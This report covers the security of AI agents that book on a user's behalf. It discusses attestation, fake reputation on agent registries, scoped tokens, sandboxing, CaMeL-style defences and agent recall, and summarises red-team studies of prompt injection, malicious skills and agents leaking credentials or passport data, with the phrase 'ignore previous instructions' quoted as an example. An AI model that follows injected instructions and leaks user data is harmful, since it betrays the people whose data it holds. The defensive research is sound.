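A signed card does not reveal which program is running on the hotel provider's server. Hardware attestation could. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read or alter, known as a trusted execution environment. A booking might then work like this:

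1. An independent reviewer examines the hotel program $P_0$ and publishes its hash, $H(P_0)$.
2. The provider loads a program $P$ into the protected area, and the processor computes its hash.
3. The assistant sends a random number $r$, so the provider cannot reuse an old reply.
4. The processor signs the hash, the random number and a public key $k$ whose private half stays in the protected area:

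$$A = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}\big(H(P),\ r,\ k\big)$$

5. The assistant checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and confirms that $H(P) = H(P_0)$. It then encrypts the guest's details with $k$.

If the provider switched to a program that sold passport numbers, the hash would change and the assistant would refuse to send any data.

Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. A reviewer might have missed a hidden trigger. The program might also download new instructions after it starts, or send each request to a language model outside the protected area, and the hash would cover neither the instructions nor the model. A hotel-booking agent also has to pass the guest's name to the hotel's computers, which the attestation doesn't cover. Attestation also depends on the processor having no flaw that lets an attacker into the protected area.

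It also requires the provider to let somebody inspect a program that it may regard as a trade secret. Every update changes the hash, so a provider that updates its agent daily would need a new review each day.

### When reputation deters theft

An honest past can deter a provider from stealing only if the provider would lose more by being caught than it would gain. Suppose the hotel agent earns its provider $v$ in each period, and the provider values income one period later at a fraction $d$ of the same income today. Its honest business is then worth

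$$v + vd + vd^2 + \dots = \frac{v}{1-d}$$

With $v = 100$ and $d = 0.99$, this comes to 10,000. If the provider could sell its customers' passport data once for $G = 5{,}000$ and would then be excluded forever, it would lose more than it gained by stealing the data.

Now suppose the provider can return under a free new name, earns nothing for ten periods while it rebuilds trust, and then earns 100 again. It loses its honest income only in the period of the theft and the ten that follow:

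$$\frac{v\,(1-d^{11})}{1-d} \approx 1{,}047$$

Stealing now earns almost five times what it costs, and the provider could steal again under the new name. To make the theft unprofitable, the registry would have to keep newcomers from earning anything for 68 periods.

Even permanent exclusion deters theft only if someone detects it. If customers discovered only one theft in ten, the expected loss from exclusion would fall from 10,000 to about 1,000, and stealing would be profitable again. Copying data rarely leaves evidence on the customer's side, so a low detection rate is realistic for remote agents. The possible gain $G$ also tends to grow as an agent becomes more trusted, because more customers send it their data.

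*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models this problem mathematically. Players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but players can change names for free. In every round, newcomers replace a share $\alpha$ of the players.

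If players had to keep their names, they could sustain almost full cooperation. With free name changes, a cheat can come back looking like an innocent newcomer, so established players have to treat all newcomers badly for a while. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". They prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better than an average payoff of about

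$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

If a tenth of the players leave each round, free names reduce the group's earnings to 0.947 of what they could be, a loss of about 5%. Honest newcomers bear this loss in their first round. On an agent marketplace, they might start with a low ranking or be limited to small jobs that involve no personal data.

Friedman and Resnick also consider charging for names. In the hotel example, a fee of about 4,000 would deter the theft, but it equals forty periods of honest income and would keep out many small providers. A refundable bond would burden honest providers less, though some authority would have to decide when a provider forfeits it.

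One way to keep banned publishers from returning under new names is to let each person obtain only one identifier in a given community. An intermediary checks who the person is and signs the identifier without seeing it, much as someone can sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Nobody could then link the identifier to the publisher's real name. The scheme depends on the intermediary being able to tell people apart, and it would be harder to apply to companies because one person can own several.

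### Inventing a crowd

Somebody who can create many names can also write many reviews. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named this kind of deception and showed that, without a central authority to check identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under conditions that Douceur considers unrealistic for a large network.

Requiring recommendations from existing members does not stop a fraudster from adding many accounts. If a registry accepts any hotel agent that three members vouch for, a fraudster who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as they want.

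Making applicants solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation also has limited value. A fraudster with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest applicant can pass as 50 applicants, even if everyone has to solve the puzzle at the same time. If applicants can join at different times, as on any ordinary registry, the fraudster can create any number of accounts by reusing the same computers for each one.

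A registry with a central operator could do better by checking that each account belongs to a different person or company. An email address or a free GitHub account does not prove this.

### Ratings on ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agent registries on public blockchains, where anyone can register without an operator's permission. Its identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file describing its services. A reputation registry stores ratings, and a validation registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, including hardware attestations.

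*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. It counted 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file listing at least one service. It found no working deployment of the validation registry. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) excluded the registry for lack of meaningful data.

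The reputation registry's only rule against fake reviews is that an agent's owner or authorised operator may not rate the agent. An owner can get around this rule by opening another wallet. To find such reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer's wallet, and flagged groups of reviewers whose first money came from the same wallet.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
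|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money does not prove a shared owner. An exchange or agent platform may fund many unrelated users, so the flagged shares may be too high. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving repeated scores with the same labels, which looks much more like automation than customers reviewing a service.

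Hardly any ratings came with evidence that the reviewer had used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment that agents there usually accept.

The standard's own summary function takes a plain average, which makes scores easy to move. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, one further rating of

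$$(n+1)\,\tau - n\,m$$

changes the average to any target $\tau$. The registry accepts enormous positive and negative numbers, so a single rating of about −155,000 could have reduced the most-rated agent's average from 99.9 to zero. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this trick but not a slower version of it. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs only four more ratings of 100 to reach 90. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues tested needed just one.

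The standard warns against averaging ratings from all reviewers and leaves the filtering to other services, which would have little reliable data. The amounts at stake were also tiny, with median payments of $0.70 per agent on Base, and Xiong and colleagues did not investigate whether anyone lost money because of a false rating. The study shows that ratings were cheap to fake and that many probably were fake, but not that thieves used them to win customers.

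Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell. The payment address resets after a sale, but the ratings are tied to the agent's number, so the buyer inherits them. The blockchain records the transfer publicly, which gives an assistant a chance to notice it.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using medians, limiting each reviewer's influence and requiring proof of a real transaction. Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, though perhaps not by much, because an owner could pay its own agent from a second wallet and keep the money. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a blockchain can preserve records but cannot establish whether information is true. An honest customer may also give five stars to a hotel agent that secretly copied her passport, much as malicious Chrome extensions earned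 nearly perfect ratings.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of fake identities through a network of trust. Each honest agent extends a fixed amount of trust to agents it knows, and a group of fake identities can receive no more trust in total than honest agents have extended to it. A fraudster would therefore have no more influence with a thousand accounts than with one. This design also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage, because those whom nobody knows would start with no influence.

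## How to limit the damage and recall a bad agent

Some dishonest hotel agents will pass every check, so the travel company should also limit in advance how much harm one could do. It can restrict both what a remote agent receives and what an installed component can reach. Nearly all measurements of these limits come from laboratory tests. The evidence on recall comes from a real campaign that used installed components and from a formal analysis of delegated tasks.

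### Sending only what the booking needs

The simplest way to limit the damage is to send the hotel agent only the fields that each step of the booking requires. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) points out that data the agent never receives does not need to be protected on its side.

Deciding what a task needs is harder. People describe tasks in ordinary language, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* notes that a program then has to infer the necessary data from the meaning of the request, sometimes before the exact needs are known. For example, a guest has to tell a hotel about using a wheelchair, but not about a hospital appointment.

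Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested a flexible version of this idea. An assistant planned trips by talking to an outside agent that tried to extract private data or manipulate the plan. The researchers placed two filters around the assistant:

- **The outgoing filter** rewrites the user's records before the assistant reads them. A home address becomes "the Paris area", an exact age becomes "adult", and the spending history disappears. The filter never receives the outside agent's messages, so the agent has no way to persuade it.
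- **The incoming filter** turns the outside agent's messages into fixed fields, such as room type and price per night. A language model does the conversion, then an ordinary program deletes any field or value that the rules don't allow. Hotel names cannot all be listed beforehand, so the program replaces them with labels. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as "hotel_3".

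The table shows GPT-5's results on travel planning. The last column gives the share of the task's required parts that the assistant completed during the privacy attacks.

| Filters in use | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Manipulation attacks that succeeded | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Outgoing only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Incoming only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
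| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The incoming filter reduced privacy leaks as well as manipulation, because it removed the persuasive wording that had drawn out the data. The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. GPT-5's completion rate barely fell, Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90.5% to 86.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 83.1% to 96.2%.

The main drawback was the setup, since each new field of work needs its own rules. A language model derived the rules from logged conversations, including examples of attacks, and the outgoing rules for travel ran to 109 lines. Protection was also weaker outside travel. With Claude Sonnet 4, privacy attacks succeeded 7.3% of the time in travel planning, but the average across travel, property and insurance was 16.8%.

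Giving the assistant less precise data also helps protect the user's spending limit. If the assistant has only a budget range, such as "100 to 150 euros", a hotel agent cannot get it to reveal the exact limit by trying one price after another. Another component, such as the payment system, then has to enforce that limit.

### A token for one booking

Ordinary access tokens describe a type of action. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a token that permits transfers but cannot specify a transfer of $100 to Bob. The hotel agent should instead get something like this:

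$$\text{token} = (\text{this agent},\ \text{this booking},\ \text{one charge},\ \text{at most 600 euros},\ \text{15 minutes})$$

The payment service checks all five conditions, so neither the assistant nor the hotel agent can talk its way past them. If the company has $n$ such tokens outstanding, each with a cap of $c$, dishonest agents can charge at most

$$L_{\max} = n\,c$$

With 40 open bookings, that is 24,000 euros. Shorter lifetimes reduce $n$, because fewer tokens are valid at once.

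Parts of this already exist. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes extensions to OAuth that restrict a token to one recipient and add structured details, which could include an amount. *Beyond OAuth* argues that if every call needs its own permission, the user ends up confirming every step. A cap that follows automatically from the company's travel policy would avoid most of those prompts. But the service that accepts the token has to support such conditions, and many older systems offer only a fixed key, which, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), cannot express a task's purpose or a time limit. The same paper covers tokens that work only for a holder who can prove possession of a secret key. These stop a thief from using a stolen copy, but they don't help here, because the hotel agent is the rightful holder.

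The company can also keep the real credential in a vault. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a design in which the agent holds only a reference, called a handle. When the agent needs a service, the vault either makes the call itself or issues a short-lived token for that one call. A stolen handle doesn't reveal the credential, and the company can cancel access by invalidating the handle. The vault still has to compare each request with the booking, or a dishonest agent could use its valid handle to ask for something else.

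### Isolation and outbound limits

An installed hotel component should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own folder and no access to the mailbox or the assistant's passwords. The sandbox should let it connect only to the booking service's address. Operating systems have offered such protections for decades, and two studies from 2026 tested how well agent platforms apply them.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tried 16 attacks on four agents, mostly with the recommended settings. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, and 11 succeeded against NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. Seven succeeded against Nanobot and seven against IronClaw, although four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw, partly because it has fewer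 features.

Sandboxing protected the computer itself, and only OpenClaw let the attacker collect stored credentials or overwrite the agent's own program. Outbound limits were much weaker. Only NemoClaw refused to fetch arbitrary web addresses, and all four agents could still send messages to strangers. A hotel component that cannot reach the web could therefore prompt the assistant to email the passport number. Outbound limits have to cover email, chat and every other tool that can carry text, as well as web traffic.

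*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 406 attacks on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a hardened variant with fewer features. The attacks used malicious skills, altered memory, leaks through ordinary tools, and instructions hidden in documents. The researchers planted fake credentials and searched nine output channels for them. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

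| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

NemoClaw made almost no difference here, probably because the fake credentials were in the agent's own workspace, inside the sandbox. Sandboxing the whole assistant does not separate the hotel component from the assistant's other data.

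SeClaw helped the two GPT models a great deal and the others very little. Some of its advantage came from removing features. Malicious plug-ins, which run as code inside the agent's own process, succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw with all five models. They never succeeded on SeClaw, because it does not load any plug-ins bundled with skills, including legitimate ones.

Hardening also led to leaks in new places. On OpenClaw, a model could leave a password out of a free-text notification. SeClaw replaced the notification with a form that had a required message field, and Gemini 3.1 Pro put the real password in it. With that model, instructions hidden in documents succeeded 58% of the time on OpenClaw and 71% on SeClaw. A company therefore needs to test its protections with the model it uses, and again whenever it changes models.

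### Treating replies as data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps any instructions in the hotel agent's reply away from the model that decides what to do. For the Lisbon trip, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that searches for hotels, picks the cheapest suitable one, books it and emails the employee.
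2. The hotel agent's reply goes into a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as the price from the reply.
4. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may read it, then checks these labels against the company's rules before every tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.

If the reply includes an order to forward the guest's passport, nothing happens, because the program has no such step.

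This protection can fail when the assistant passes work to another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A hidden instruction in the applicant database passed harmlessly through the database agent and the orchestrator. The orchestrator then pasted the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the data to an outside email address as well as to Julie.

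Multi-CaMeL is a defense that splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of sealed values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. In tests with 949 attacks on each of five models, the attacks' average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection.

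The drop in completed tasks was larger. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, ordinary CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before the tools returned any output. Developers also had to document the format of every tool's output in advance.

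A travel company could use multi-CaMeL among its own agents, but it cannot make an unknown hotel provider's server follow the same rules. Abdelnabi and colleagues also argue that fixed plans work poorly in open conversations. For example, if the hotel is full and its agent proposes different dates, the assistant may need to take a step that isn't in its plan.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences against an attacker that rewrote its hidden instructions after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of five models it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict an agent's actions, lowered task completion by at most seven points. The filter PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted.

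The wording of the user's request also affected how often attacks succeeded. Without any defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, and at most 63.9% of the time when the user named the action. A request like "Book three nights in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night" is therefore safer than "Deal with the travel email".

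### Confirming serious actions

Even a well-restricted assistant will sometimes attempt a costly action. After demonstrating the unauthorised share purchase, Unit 42 recommended that the software running the agent pause before any such action and ask the user to approve it through a channel the model cannot influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app. The message should be built from the payment request itself, such as "Pay 540 euros to this hotel", because a manipulated assistant might describe the payment misleadingly.

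Asking for confirmation too often defeats its purpose. If a company makes 200 bookings a day and each involves six actions, confirming every action means 1,200 prompts a day, compared with 200 for confirming only payments. Pirch and colleagues warn that malicious skills can exploit people's habit of approving requests without reading them.

Unit 42 also suggests comparing each message from the remote agent with the original task and ending the conversation if it strays from that task. This might catch a sudden request to buy shares, but it would probably miss a series of questions about acceptable room prices, since those all concern the booking.

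### What these limits cannot prevent

A hotel agent can still keep or resell data that it needed for the booking. A confirmation prompt doesn't prevent this, because the employee did want to send her name and dates to a hotel.

A malicious agent can also return a wrong answer that looks right. Suppose it falsely reports that every room under 150 euros is taken. The price and availability fields are valid and contain no hidden instructions, so CaMeL would run whatever steps its program has for when cheap rooms run out. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs, although it cannot add new branches.

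In an innocent example from the same tests, some agents that could not find data for the exact machine or dates requested returned data for similar ones. The program that had called them sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. A hotel agent could likewise quote prices for the wrong week. The assistant can check that the dates match and compare prices with a second source, but the comparison helps only if that source gets its data from a different provider.

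### Why delisting is not enough

After the operators removed the malicious Paperclip skills, Zenity Labs warned that copies of the instructions might remain in other repositories, on sites that collect skills and on users' computers. TechRadar reported that people who had already installed the skills had to remove them by hand. Phone makers, by contrast, can sometimes disable a bad app remotely. Uninstalling the skills would not have recovered the stolen passwords.

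| What remains after delisting | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Installed copies | Find and remove each one |
| Notes in the agent's memory, altered settings, scheduled jobs | Restore a clean copy from before the installation, or rebuild |
| Passwords and keys that the component could read | Replace them |
| A remote agent's tokens and unfinished tasks | Cancel the tokens and block late actions |
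| Data already sent | Ask for deletion and warn the people affected |

Zenity advised companies to search their network logs for the attacker's addresses and to treat any computer that had run the malicious program as fully compromised. If a company could not rule out that the program had run, Zenity advised replacing every credential the program could have reached.

Harmful changes to an agent's memory are particularly hard to handle. SeClaw audits its memory and can restore earlier snapshots, but Niu and colleagues found that these features reduced the success rate of memory attacks by only about one percentage point. Snapshots may be more useful after someone has discovered an attack and knows which date to go back to.

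A remote agent is also difficult to stop because, under both A2A and MCP, cancelling a task only asks the other side to stop, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains. Suppose the company cancels a booking at noon, receives an acknowledgement and revokes the hotel agent's token. The charge can still go through at one o'clock if the agent had already queued it with the payment service and the service does not check the token again.

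Zhu and Wang propose a barrier at the service that carries out an agent's actions. Once a company withdraws a permission, for example, the payment service refuses any new charge that depends on that permission, including queued charges. In a small simulation, the service accepted a late action in three runs without the barrier but not in two runs with it. Work covered by another valid permission can continue, so cancelling one employee's booking need not cancel her colleague's.

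They also show that a company cannot certify that a provider has stopped if the provider supplies no usable evidence. The company should then record the result as "indeterminate" and not treat a timeout as success. This would probably apply to most remote agents from an open registry.

### What a working recall needs

A company needs an inventory of the agents it has recruited so that it can tell whether a warning applies. Each record should include the version and hash of an installed component, or the address and agent card of a remote agent. It should also list the agent's users, the data sent to it, the tokens issued to it and any known subcontractors. An assistant may recruit agents in the middle of a task, so the software around it has to create these records automatically.

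**The assistant can check a revocation list before every use of an agent.** Suppose it makes ten bookings an hour through the hotel agent. If it downloads the list once a day, it could make up to 240 more bookings after the agent is listed. If it downloads the list every five minutes, it would make about one.

The company also has to decide what the assistant does when the list of banned agents is unavailable. If the assistant keeps working, an attacker can keep a banned agent in use by blocking access to the list. If it stops, an ordinary outage halts all bookings. A reasonable compromise is to allow searches that contain no personal data and refuse payments. The list also needs an appeals process, or a competitor could get an honest hotel agent banned with a false report.

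The inventory should let the company cancel every token linked to the agent in one step, including tokens that the agent passed on. Where a service does not support this, a short expiry time limits how long the tokens keep working.

**Notice to users.** A useful warning gives the affected versions and dates, the data involved and the steps to take. The travel company should also contact colleagues and family members whose details it sent. A registry can warn installers directly only if it knows who they are. Keeping such records creates a privacy risk, because anyone who stole them would learn which companies run which software.

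The travel company can build the inventory and cancel its own tokens without help, but a shared revocation list needs an operator. A marketplace can maintain the list and require providers to cooperate with a recall. If the company found the hotel agent through a card on the open web, there may be nobody to maintain the list or send the warning.
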